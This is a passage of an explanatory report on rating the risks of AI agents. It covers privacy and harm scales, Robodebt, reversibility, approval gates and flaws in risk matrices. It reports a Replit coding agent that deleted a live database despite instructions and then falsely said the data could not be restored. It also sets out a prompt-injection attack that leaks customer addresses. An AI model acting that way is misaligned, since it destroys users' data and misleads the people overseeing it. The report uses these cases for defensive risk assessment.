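| Major | "Serious misuse of sensitive private data" affects a large part of the population |
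| Severe | The system could expose sensitive information about a vast number of people, with severe harm and a risk of identity theft |

The privacy row covers the sensitivity, amount and source of the data. An earlier list from the Digital Transformation Agency mentioned only sensitivity. The change helps with the problem of combined data, because an assessor can rate a large collection of ordinary records higher than a few of them.

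The current table has no separate row for wrong decisions. In the earlier pilot, assessors used the Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment* to rate the risk of "influencing decision-making" that affects people, organisations or the environment. Assessors now have to consider the effects of a wrong decision under discrimination, harm or another row. This avoids counting the same mistake twice, but a hurried team that thinks mainly about leaks could overlook the risk of wrong decisions.

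#### From consequence to risk level

In the Australian risk matrix, a moderate loss of privacy is a low risk if it is rare, a medium risk if it is unlikely, possible or likely, and a high risk if it is almost certain. A major loss of privacy is already a high risk if it is possible.

Small differences in the likelihood rating can therefore decide how much scrutiny a project gets. In the pilot, a single medium rating required the agency to complete a full assessment, unless it changed the project enough to make every rating low. A risk with a minor consequence was rated low if its likelihood was "unlikely" and medium if it was "possible".

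The likelihood rating often depends on whether likelihood is measured per case or per year. Suppose the retailer's agent reveals one customer's details to another in one case out of 5,000. With 10,000 cases a month, this would happen about twice a month on average, and the chance of at least one such error in a given month would be about 86%. If the loss of privacy is minor, the risk is low when the retailer rates likelihood per case, but medium when it rates likelihood per year, because the error is almost certain to happen within a year. The annual figure is better for assigning a risk tier to the whole agent, because the agent will handle all of those cases.

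The wording of the consequence levels can also blur the distinction between consequence and likelihood. The privacy row's severe level refers to the "potential" to expose information, which partly describes likelihood. An assessor who lowers the consequence rating because exposure seems improbable, and then chooses a low likelihood for the same reason, counts the improbability twice. It is safer to rate the consequence as if the event had already happened.

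### Whose loss counts?

Companies often measure business impact in money. A retailer with annual sales of $50 million might reasonably rate a $1,500 loss as insignificant, since it is 0.003% of sales. But for a customer who earns $2,000 a month, a missing $1,500 refund is about three weeks' pay, and a rating based on the retailer's sales barely reflects that loss.

Public bodies can have a similar problem if their scales depend on how many people an error affects. Suppose the retailer's agent, or a government one, gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner. In the Australian table's privacy row, the closest description is probably the minor one, because the agent has exposed a small amount of data about one person. The harm row doesn't fit well either, because its minor level describes isolated incidents that affect the public mildly and its severe level describes widespread,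 profound harm. The Digital Transformation Agency calls its descriptions illustrative, so an assessor can choose a higher level, but the wording doesn't encourage it.

FIPS 199 covers this case better because its high level includes harm to individuals that involves loss of life or life-threatening injury, with no minimum number of people. An organisation can do the same by rating the harm to the worst-affected person separately from its own loss.

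#### The Robodebt scheme

Robodebt, an Australian welfare scheme, caused grave harm through calculations that looked small and routine. Under the scheme, the government tried to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received benefits as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations.

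The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the government took annual income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost the job, and then correctly reported no earnings while receiving benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation would show A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and produce a debt the person didn't owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

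Robodebt was rule-based automation and did not use machine learning. The Royal Commission described "a system of business rules" that was extremely rigid, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Anton van den Hengel, who directed an AI research centre in Adelaide, called it "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale" (Bushell-Embling, 2023, *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*). The case is therefore not evidence of how often AI models make mistakes, but it is still useful for rating impact, because a false debt does the same harm whether a fixed rule or a model produces it.

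A data sensitivity rating would have done little to prevent the harm. Income isn't one of the special categories in Article 9. The false debts came from wrong conclusions the government drew from tax records, not from a leak, so better encryption wouldn't have prevented them.

A rating of business impact could have been even more misleading. The 2015 budget projected that the scheme would recoup A$1.5 billion, which made it look like a gain. A mistaken debt of, say, A$2,000 would hardly register in a national budget, but someone on benefits might be unable to pay it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". The inquiry also linked the scheme to at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of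 the illegal welfare debt*.

The harm did eventually become a loss to the government, with the total cost exceeding A$2.4 billion after several class actions, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). But the government had to pay only because the people affected and their advocates fought for years, as AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) pointed out when the known cost was lower. Business impact therefore depends partly on whether victims can fight back. An organisation that counts only its own expected losses will give its lowest ratings to mistakes that harm people unlikely to complain or sue.

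#### Repeated errors

Robodebt was also too large for its impact to be rated on a single case. Figures in the government's response add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the scheme's three main phases. Not every review led to a debt, let alone a false one, but the flawed method could affect a very large number of people. Unlike an official who misreads one payslip, a faulty rule repeats its mistake in every case with the same pattern of earnings.

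About four-fifths of those reviews were in the two phases that began in 2017 or later. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. Whatever rating the scheme deserved at launch, the complaints were a reason to raise it before starting hundreds of thousands of further reviews. According to iTnews, the commission also warned that future programs using more complex AI could do even more damage, given their speed and scale and the greater difficulty of tracing their failures.

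Two recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would improve an impact rating for almost any AI system. The commission wanted officials to document the assumptions behind a program's budget, including the sources of their data. It also wanted Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, to document which groups of vulnerable people each compliance program might affect, and to consult advocacy bodies about them. An assessor who imagines only an average recipient may think a disputed debt is an inconvenience, while a welfare adviser is more likely to know about a client with no payslips, savings or reliable internet connection.

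### Rating the retailer's agent

The retailer can now rate its agent's five actions for data sensitivity and business impact, with a separate column for harm to the customer. For each rating, it assumes that the error has happened once and nobody has caught it.

| Action | Data sensitivity | Business impact | Harm to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a delivery question | Medium | Low | Usually low, but high if an address reaches a dangerous person |
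| Draft a reply | High | Medium | Medium |
| Pay a refund | Medium | Low for $15, medium for $1,500 | Medium |
| Cancel an order | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Change the bank account for refunds | High | Medium | High |

Draft replies rate high for data sensitivity because the agent reads whole conversations, in which customers may mention an illness or a family dispute. Business impact is medium because a reply can contain a promise the retailer then has to keep. These ratings assume an employee sends the draft without reading it.

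If the agent refunds too much, the retailer loses money and the customer gains. If it refuses a valid claim, the retailer keeps money that it owes, so a scale based only on business loss would rate the mistake as harmless or even profitable. Such a scale would also understate the harm of a mistaken cancellation, because the retailer loses only the profit on one sale, while the customer may have to spend a cold week without a heater.

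Draft replies and account changes have the same data sensitivity rating, although a draft affects no one until an employee sends it. Both also have the same business impact rating as a large refund. The account change stands out only in the last column, because an impostor could collect several refunds before the customer noticed.

The retailer also needs to rate the total loss over a month or a year. If the agent overpaid 200 refunds a month by $15 each, each error would be too small to worry about, but the retailer would lose $36,000 a year. Two mistaken refunds of $1,500 every month would add up to the same loss, but employees would be far more likely to notice them.

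## How does the action that follows an output change the risk?

The action that follows an output determines who can still catch a mistake and how much of the damage anyone can repair. The retailer's draft replies and its bank account changes have the same ratings for data sensitivity and business impact. However, an employee reads a draft before the customer does, while an account change that the agent makes by itself takes effect without anyone checking it.

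### A scale of downstream actions

Downstream actions fall roughly into five levels.

| Level | Example from the retailer | Who can still stop an error |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The agent tells a customer when a parcel will arrive | The reader, if they have a reason to doubt the answer |
| Recommend | The agent advises an employee to accept a late return | The employee, who makes the decision and carries it out |
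| Draft for approval | The agent writes a reply for an employee to send | The employee, who only has to approve it |
| Execute reversibly | The agent cancels an order that is still in the warehouse | Nobody beforehand, but anyone who notices in time can undo it |
| Execute irreversibly | The agent pays a refund into a stranger's account | Nobody, once the payment has gone |

A person makes the final decision at both the second level, where the agent recommends an action, and the third, where it drafts one, but an error may be easier to miss at the third. An employee who follows a recommendation still has to open the order and enter the amount, and may notice that something is wrong while doing so. A draft needs only a final click, so a tired reviewer may approve it without seeing the error.

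The scale measures how many chances there are to stop an error, not how much harm the error would do. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that a cake contains no nuts, it has only given information, but the customer can't check the answer and nobody at the retailer has seen it. The retailer still needs its separate rating for harm to the customer.

Messages are also hard to place on the scale. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, along with permanently deleting data, which would put every automatic reply at the top. That seems too strict for a message that gives the wrong delivery date, because a second message can usually correct it. The top level is right for a message that discloses someone's address or makes a promise the retailer must keep.

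IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space", and the agent's freedom to decide how to reach a goal its autonomy. The two can vary separately. For example, a research agent may plan all its own steps but only read, while a payroll agent may follow a fixed procedure and move a great deal of money. The five levels mostly describe the action-space.

### What makes an action hard to undo

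Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on its effects outside the software. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which are easy to reschedule, with one that sends emails to people outside the organisation. It adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates an obligation, such as a contract or a sale. An employee can quickly correct the database entry for a sale, but the other party may still insist on the deal.

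An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. The retailer can undo a change of bank account without losing money until the next refund goes out, and perhaps not at all afterwards. It could extend that time by waiting two days before a new account takes effect and notifying the customer through the old contact details. The agent would perform the same action, but the customer would have time to object.

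An action carries more risk when it affects more people or records, because someone has to correct each error. If the agent cancels one order by mistake, an employee might restore it in four minutes. If a fault makes it cancel 600 orders overnight, restoring them all takes 40 hours, and by then other customers will have bought some of the stock. A limit of 20 cancellations an hour would keep an eight-hour fault from cancelling more than 160 orders.

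The risk of a payment depends on who receives it as well as on the amount. A regular customer who receives $200 too much will probably return it or accept a deduction from a later refund, but a fraudster won't do either.

People who are affected by an AI agent's actions but don't use it are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a gym member asks an agent to get her into a full class, and it cancels another member's booking. If someone on the waiting list takes the free place at once, the agent can't restore the original booking, even though booking and cancelling normally take one click each. Asking the user for approval might not help, because she stands to benefit from the cancellation. The member who loses the place may not find out until arriving for the class.

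#### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit, a company that sells AI tools for building software, had deleted his live database. He had told the agent not to make changes. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

Lemkin gave the agent an instruction, but nothing in the system enforced it. IMDA recommends enforcing limits in the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" limits that exist only in its instructions. If the agent had only had access to a test copy, the same mistake would have been a minor inconvenience.

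The false statement about recovery also matters for the rating, because an organisation shouldn't rely on an agent to judge whether its own action is reversible. The organisation should restore a backup before launch, time how long that takes, and use the result in the rating.

### Risk tiers that count actions

Most data classifications give the same rating to an agent that only reads accounts and one that also spends money. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* addresses this by adding an AI system's actions, influence on decisions, autonomy and outside exposure to the university's existing data classification.

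| Tier | Features that point to it | Controls added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low-risk data, read-only actions, internal information, easy reversal | A checklist before deployment and repeated reassessment |
| Moderate | Analysis of internal business data, influence on internal decisions, limited use of tools in defined workflows | Monitoring, accuracy tests and a route to a person |
| High | Tool calls that affect sensitive data, work across major systems without human oversight, actions that are hard or impossible to reverse | Human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review and a tested kill switch |

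A single feature can put a system in the high tier. Stanford gives customer service chatbots as an example of moderate risk, but the retailer's agent would be high-risk under these criteria because it pays refunds. A system can also match more than one tier. A tool that only summarises medical records matches the low tier because it is read-only, and the high tier because it handles highly sensitive data. It is safer to use the highest tier with a matching feature.

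Stanford also sorts agents by where they act and who receives their outputs. For a personal assistant, the main concern is that someone will paste sensitive data into it. For an agent inside a department, the main concern is privileged action at scale, such as an unauthorised change to many records. For an agent that deals with applicants, patients or the public, it is legal and reputational damage. This second label is useful because two agents with identical tools can expose very different people to their mistakes.

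Within these tiers, Stanford advises requiring human approval for external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, software deployments and updates to official records. The list is easy to apply because it has no thresholds. But if 6,000 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly cases were delivery questions and an employee spent one minute approving each answer, the approvals would take 100 hours of staff time a month.

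Singapore's framework leaves more room for judgement. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind in the world. The original version named the scope and reversibility of actions as risk factors, and the May update added system complexity and the use of outside suppliers. IMDA wants approval for irreversible and other high-stakes actions, and for unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Requiring approval for unusual actions can catch harmful ones that nobody thought to list, but it needs enough past data to define what is usual.

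Approvals also differ in how long they last. Tencent's coding agent can read files without approval. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a type of command can last for a whole project. Long-lasting permission saves time, but the developer who grants it is approving future actions without seeing them.

### Checking each action before it runs

A risk tier covers the whole agent, so it can't distinguish a $15 refund from a $1,500 one. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a proposed framework for checking individual actions in finance, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It places a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026). The framework sets no supervisory expectations.

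At the checkpoint, software verifies the agent's identity and authority, then compares the proposed action with the firm's controls and risk thresholds. According to Fintech News Singapore, there are four possible results:

- The action goes ahead automatically.
- The software rejects it.
- A person reviews it first.
- The action goes ahead, but the software flags it for monitoring.

The retailer could use all four. It could pay a $15 refund automatically, refer a $1,500 refund request to an employee, and reject any refund larger than the original purchase. It could let the agent cancel an order that hasn't been packed but flag the case if the same customer had cancelled five others that week. Flagging suits only actions that someone can still undo when they read the flag, so the retailer shouldn't use it for bank account changes.

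A firm can build the checkpoint into the agent, so that the agent produces a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. A gateway seems safer for an existing agent because it doesn't depend on the agent to report its planned actions. But it can only stop calls that pass through it, so the firm also has to block any other route to those systems.

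Firms have tried SAFR with agents that make routine payments within set limits, review documents for compliance, and draft client materials, according to A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control*. The article gives no figures for errors caught or missed. The checkpoint can only apply the rules it has, so a small payment to an impostor may pass if the paperwork is in order.

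### Should approval relax as an agent proves reliable?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, lists human oversight as one of ten principles for managing agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The others include least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs, and interruptibility, the ability to stop the agent. The Consensus notes that the practices behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

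Some companies treat human approval as a requirement they may later relax. Stability Solutions, which builds data infrastructure, has employees vet messages from outsiders before its public-facing agent receives them, and expects to stop once the agent is safer and more reliable. Dayos plans to reconsider whether its IT agent could handle some of the high-severity requests it is now barred from handling, if new safeguards work well in real use.

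A good record is a reason to relax approval for common actions that are easy to undo, but it is much weaker evidence for rare, irreversible ones. If employees approve 300 refunds and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, since an agent with that rate would have roughly a 5% chance of getting all 300 right. The retailer might process 300 refunds in a week. At 20 bank account changes a month, it would need 15 months to reach 300, and the record would still include only the errors that employees noticed.

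Keeping human approval can be expensive. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent. He argues that each checkpoint should have a stated purpose and that banks should examine whether it changes outcomes. Simply counting changed outcomes could undervalue checkpoints that prevent rare disasters. An employee who approves 500 account changes and stops one theft has changed very few outcomes, but preventing that theft may justify the cost of all the reviews.

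### What agents do in practice

Most agent actions are fairly harmless, judging by the largest dataset available here, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface. A tool call is a single step in which an agent uses a tool, for example to edit a file or send a message. Claude rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10 and judged whether a person was involved.

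| Finding | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| A person appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |
| The action appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's ratings by hand, the ratings of no human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. On the other hand, customers may review an agent's work in systems that Anthropic can't see.

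The irreversible share amounts to about 8,000 calls. The percentages are separate, so it is unclear how many of those calls a person supervised. All 8,000 could be among the 27% without apparent human involvement. The sample also counts steps rather than tasks, so an agent that made 25 calls per task would, at the sample's average rate, take one irreversible action every five tasks.

The average is a poor guide for the retailer because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make long series of edits that are easy to undo. Anthropic gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and a customer-service agent does that all day.

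Anthropic treats the risk scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged only 2.2, which may be too low if the trades used real money. Anthropic couldn't tell whether such trades were real or simulated, and it believes that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

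Human supervision was less common for harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls for highly complex ones. The most likely reason is that a person can approve three steps but can't practically approve 300.

A similar change happens as people gain experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

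That argument is strongest for reversible work. A programmer can test code before releasing it and discard it if it fails. Anthropic, which sells these agents and benefits from lighter rules, acknowledges that checking may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a person who is only monitoring an agent has even less time to stop a payment.

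### Why separate ratings can miss the danger

An agent can be more dangerous than any of its separate ratings suggests. Reading customer records, reading incoming email and sending email are all ordinary tasks, but an agent that does all three could be made to email the records to an attacker. This is possible because language models can follow instructions in text they are only supposed to read. Planting such instructions in an email or on a web page is called prompt injection.

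Suppose a stranger writes to the retailer about a late parcel and adds a line telling the agent to include the last ten customers' addresses in its reply. If the agent obeys, the stranger gets the addresses without breaking into anything, and the agent never exceeds its permissions.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, published a security guideline in 2025 called the "Agents Rule of Two". In general terms, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of these properties at once:

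- It takes in content that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or send information out.

Removing any one of them breaks the attack on the retailer. If the agent read only messages from employees, the stranger couldn't reach it. If it could see only the record of the customer it had already identified, it would have no other addresses to reveal. If an employee had to send each reply, the addresses would get out only if the employee missed them.

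Adding a second property may change the risk little, but adding the third opens a complete path for theft. A scoring rule that sums or averages the three properties can't represent that jump, so the matrix needs a separate condition that raises the rating whenever all three are present.

IMDA reports that Google and several Singapore government agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to visit web addresses the attacker chose. In another, which involved applications for social assistance, the agent often included personal details that the application didn't need. An agent with both faults could send private information to an attacker's site.

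Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, keeps salaries and bank account numbers inside protected hardware. Its payroll agent sees only reference codes, so an attacker who took control of the agent would have no salaries or account numbers to steal. The same hardware blocks any payment above a ceiling that a director sets before each monthly run. The ceiling is base salary plus a margin, so an error smaller than the margin could still go through.

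The rule is easy to break by accident when agents work together. One agent may read outside email but have no access to customer records, while another reads the records and sends replies. The first has only one of the three properties, and the second has two. If the first passes the text of an email to the second, the pair has all three. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which security staff map every route that untrusted data can take through the system.

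An agent with only two of the properties can still be too risky, because the rule addresses attacks, not ordinary mistakes. The Replit agent, for example, deleted a database without a malicious email prompting it.

### Why a new tool needs a new rating

The retailer might have a second agent that reads order histories and emails sales forecasts to suppliers. It takes instructions only from employees and reads nothing from outside, so it has two of the three properties. A manager then adds a tool that reads suppliers' websites to improve the forecasts. Rated by itself, the tool would be low-risk because it only reads public pages. But it exposes the agent to text that outsiders control, so anyone who can edit one of those pages can now try to obtain the order histories.

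The retailer should therefore rate the whole agent again, not just the new tool. It should also do this when an existing tool gains a permission or someone raises a limit, such as increasing the refund limit from $50 to $500. Stanford requires owners to update an AI system's classification as its capabilities change. IMDA suggests defining in advance which changes start a review, including a new model, a modified tool, a different business context and worsening performance.

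Reviewing every change in full would be slow, and teams might stop reporting small ones. IMDA proposes a lighter review for minor changes such as refined instructions, a full review for a new model or greater autonomy, and an immediate new risk assessment for changes that affect high-stakes decisions. But somebody has to classify the change first, and the manager who added the website reader would probably have called it minor. Asking a short list of questions about the three properties would catch that mistake better than asking how important the change is.

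GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding agents in stages for a related reason. At first, only its own employees could use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech prepared central logging and a list of approved connections before starting to widen access. IMDA recommends that the system refuse, by default, any action that nobody has yet rated.

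## How are the factors combined, and what goes wrong?

The retailer now has several ratings for each thing its agent can do, and it has to turn them into one decision. Organisations mostly use one of four rules:

- They add the ratings, sometimes giving some factors more weight. Canada's impact score is a sum, and an average works the same way.
- They multiply the ratings, in imitation of the formula that multiplies the probability of a loss by its size.
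- They take the highest rating, as NIST does with its high water mark.
- They apply gates, which are conditions that settle the result regardless of the other ratings. "An employee must approve every irreversible action" is a gate.

### One comparison under four rules

Suppose the retailer rates each case from 1 to 4 on data sensitivity, business impact, the model's uncertainty and downstream action, with 4 the riskiest. A case gets a 1 for uncertainty if the model's reported confidence is high. For downstream action, it gets a 1 if the model informs or recommends, a 2 if it writes a draft, a 3 if it takes a reversible action and a 4 if it takes an irreversible one.

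In the first case, the agent is about to cancel a hotel's order for 300 heaters. The order contains hardly any personal data, and the agent is confident that it has understood the hotel's message. But the retailer would lose a large sale and couldn't reinstate the order, because another buyer is waiting for the stock. In the second case, the agent uses a customer's payment records to draft a settlement of her complaint, and an employee will read the draft before sending it.

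| | Cancel the bulk order | Draft the settlement | Which ranks as riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data, impact, uncertainty, action | 1, 4, 1, 4 | 3, 3, 2, 2 | |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Product | 16 | 36 | The settlement |
| Highest rating | 4 | 3 | The cancellation |
| Gate for irreversible actions | Needs approval | Gate doesn't apply | The cancellation |

The cancellation needs a check more urgently, since an employee will see the settlement anyway. But multiplying the ratings ranks the settlement higher, because all of its ratings are above 1, while two of the cancellation's ratings are 1 and don't raise its score.

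As the model becomes less confident about the cancellation, the product rises from 16 to 32, 48 and then 64. The cancellation scores higher than the settlement once its uncertainty rating reaches 3, even though the order and the stock have not changed. Misplaced confidence is more dangerous because it can lower the product from 64 to 16. The model's own confidence estimate then removes three-quarters of the apparent risk of an irreversible action. The same change would lower the sum only from 13 to 10 and leave the highest rating at 4.

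Even 64 is only a quarter of the maximum product, 256. If the retailer divided the range into four equal bands, the lowest band would contain 212 of the 256 possible combinations of ratings, including a cancellation rated 4 on three factors and 1 on the fourth.

### What the arithmetic assumes

Ratings from 1 to 4 form an ordinal scale, which puts cases in order but doesn't show how far apart the levels are. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that the numbers are only placeholders for labels. Multiplying 3 by 2 looks like an ordinary calculation, but here it means multiplying "high" by "moderate", which makes no sense.

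The ranking depends on how the retailer numbers its levels. If it used 1, 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two products would tie at 64, and the sums would be 18 for the cancellation and 12 for the settlement. If it kept 1 to 4 but made 1 the riskiest level, the products would still be 16 for the cancellation and 36 for the settlement, but the cancellation would rank first because a lower number would now mean a greater risk.

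Combining the numbers arithmetically is sometimes valid. Multiplying is correct for a real probability and a real amount of money. Adding works when every step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. If each step in likelihood makes an error ten times as probable, and each step in impact makes it ten times as expensive, one step up on either scale raises the expected loss tenfold. Two risks with the same sum then have the same expected loss. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds up ratings for severity, exposure and controllability on scales of roughly this kind. Krisper notes that people can still disagree about ratings on these scales, and that moving a borderline case down one class can halve the effort of developing a product.

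The four factors in an AI risk matrix don't fit either formula well. Data sensitivity and business impact describe separate losses, which should be added. Multiplying them would make losing the hotel's order count for less because the order contains no personal data. Uncertainty is closer to a probability, so multiplying a loss by it makes sense, but only if the rating reflects how often the model is wrong.

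Adding ratings can also count the same harm twice. If the retailer's rating for business impact already includes the cost of a data breach, a separate rating for data sensitivity adds that cost again. If the ratings are multiplied and a scale starts at 0, a single 0 makes the product 0, however high the other ratings are, as Krisper notes. A tool that used no personal data would get a risk score of 0 even if it could shut down a warehouse.

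Taking the highest rating depends much less on the numbers chosen, because renumbering the levels in the same order can't change which rating is highest. But it assumes that a 4 for data sensitivity is as serious as a 4 for business impact. UK Ministry of Defence guidance sets a similar condition, allowing a single matrix to cover different kinds of loss if they can be considered in common terms, such as money.

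Using the highest rating as the overall rating also distinguishes poorly between cases. Of the 256 possible combinations, 175 contain at least one 4, so the rule would put 68% of them in the top level. Real cases wouldn't be spread evenly, but a matrix with many factors can label almost everything high-risk. The rule also treats a case with one 4 and three 1s the same as a case with four 4s.

Gates avoid both problems because the organisation decides which ratings are enough on their own to trigger a control. The retailer could require approval for every irreversible action but respond to highly sensitive data with encryption and access limits. A gate can also depend on a combination, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The weakness of gates is that they catch only the dangers somebody foresaw.

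### Lehigh University's six sliders

Lehigh University offers a tool that scores a proposed AI use on six sliders, each from 1 (lowest risk) to 10 (highest). Every level has a written description and an example. The tool averages the six scores and places the result in one of five bands, from minimal to critical.

Suppose the retailer scores a proposal to let its agent change customers' bank accounts automatically. The retailer then adds employee approval and a detailed log to the proposal and scores it again. The numbers below are invented.

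| Slider | Automatic changes | With approval and a log |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the AI's work | 8 | 6 |
| Human oversight | 9 | 3 |
| Transparency | 4 | 2 |
| Stakes | 9 | 9 |
| Bias and fairness | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6.7 | 5.0 |

A score of 5.0 is in the moderate band. The account change would do as much harm as before if it went wrong, but this doesn't show in the average because safeguards and potential harm have equal weight. Moving the stakes slider from 1 to 10 adds 1.5 points to the score, and moving the oversight slider from 10 to 1 subtracts 1.5, so close supervision can cancel out the whole difference between trivial and extreme stakes.

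Lehigh University recommends scoring each proposal twice in this way, because the drop in the score shows how much a control helps. This is a reasonable way to compare controls, but it is risky to also use the second score to decide who reviews the project. Under the university's scheme, high-risk uses go to a committee and get an independent audit, while low-risk uses need only a catalogue entry. The second score, like any rating of residual risk, depends on the team's view of its own controls, so the first score is safer for setting the tier.

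The university warns users to look at the shape of the chart as well as the total, because one slider at 9 is a real problem even when the average looks acceptable. High ratings on individual sliders also trigger extra recommendations, such as a privacy impact assessment. These triggers are gates, and they partly correct for the way an average can hide a high rating. The tool is meant to help people make a judgement and doesn't determine whether a project complies with any rule.

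### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Ordinary matrices with only two factors, likelihood and severity, also have problems. In the best-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of matrices and compared their ratings with the underlying risk, meaning the probability of a loss multiplied by its size.

The first problem he identified is poor resolution. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. It gives many different risks the same rating. Take a matrix with five equal bands for probability and five equal bands for losses up to $1 million. A 0.21 chance of losing $210,000 and a 0.39 chance of losing $390,000 share a cell, but the expected losses are about $44,000 and $152,000. An organisation that could address only one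 of them couldn't use the matrix to choose.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the organisation numbers the probability and loss bands from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two numbers. A 0.41 chance of losing $610,000 is in the third band for probability and the fourth for loss, so it scores 12. A 0.39 chance of losing $990,000 scores only 10, even though its expected loss is higher, at about $386,000 compared with $250,000.

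Frequent small losses are easy to underrate for the same reason. Krisper repeats an example that Cox and his colleagues based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first as medium and the second as high, even though the first releases 52.5 pounds a week. A matrix like this would underrate the retailer's small but frequent overpayments in the same way.

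#### Worse than a random choice

Cox found that a risk matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the hazards being rated become less likely as they become more severe.

A four-cell matrix is enough to show this. It splits probability at 0.5 and loss at $500,000. A risk is low if it is in the lower half on both scales, medium if it is in the upper half on only one, and high if it is in the upper half on both. In this example, each risk's probability plus its loss in millions of dollars equals 0.75.

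| Probability | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | $100,000 | $65,000 | Medium |
| 0.35 | $400,000 | $140,000 | Low |
| 0.10 | $650,000 | $65,000 | Medium |

Every low risk of this kind has a larger expected loss than every medium one. Someone who followed the matrix would therefore choose wrongly every time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Real matrices won't usually be this bad, because real risks don't fall so neatly on a line. But the general pattern is common. The retailer's agent probably makes many minor mistakes about delivery dates and very few serious ones about bank accounts. The errors most likely to get too little attention are in between, such as fairly frequent mistakes on moderately large refunds.

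#### Why a better design can't fully fix it

Changing which cells are low, medium and high can't remove all the errors. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains why. A 0.5 chance of losing $200,000, a 0.25 chance of losing $400,000 and a 0.1 chance of losing $1 million all have an expected loss of $100,000. On a graph of probability against loss, risks with the same expected loss form a curve. The edges of the cells are straight, so the curve cuts through some cells, and each of those cells contains both larger and smaller risks than the ones on the curve.

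Cox therefore set a more modest standard: every risk in the top level should be larger than every risk in the bottom level. Under this standard, high cells can't be next to low cells or in the row or column for the least likely or least serious events. Cox also required that a small rise in both probability and loss not move a risk straight from low to high, and that risks of equal size not be high in one cell and low in another. Only one three-level design for a three-by-three matrix meets all these conditions. It has one high cell in the corner for the most likely and most serious events, low cells throughout the least likely and least serious bands, and medium cells everywhere else.

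The Digital Transformation Agency's matrix for AI projects is consistent with the modest standard. None of its high cells touches a low one, and no rare event or insignificant consequence is rated high. It doesn't follow the stricter design, because it rates a rare event with severe consequences as medium, and that design requires low.

This departure is sensible because Cox's design assumes that both scales are evenly spaced and that losses have an upper limit, so a very improbable event can't have a large expected loss. Severe harm to the public has no obvious limit. A government department should take a second look at a rare disaster even if a strict reading of the theorem wouldn't require it.

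### How arbitrary scales change the order

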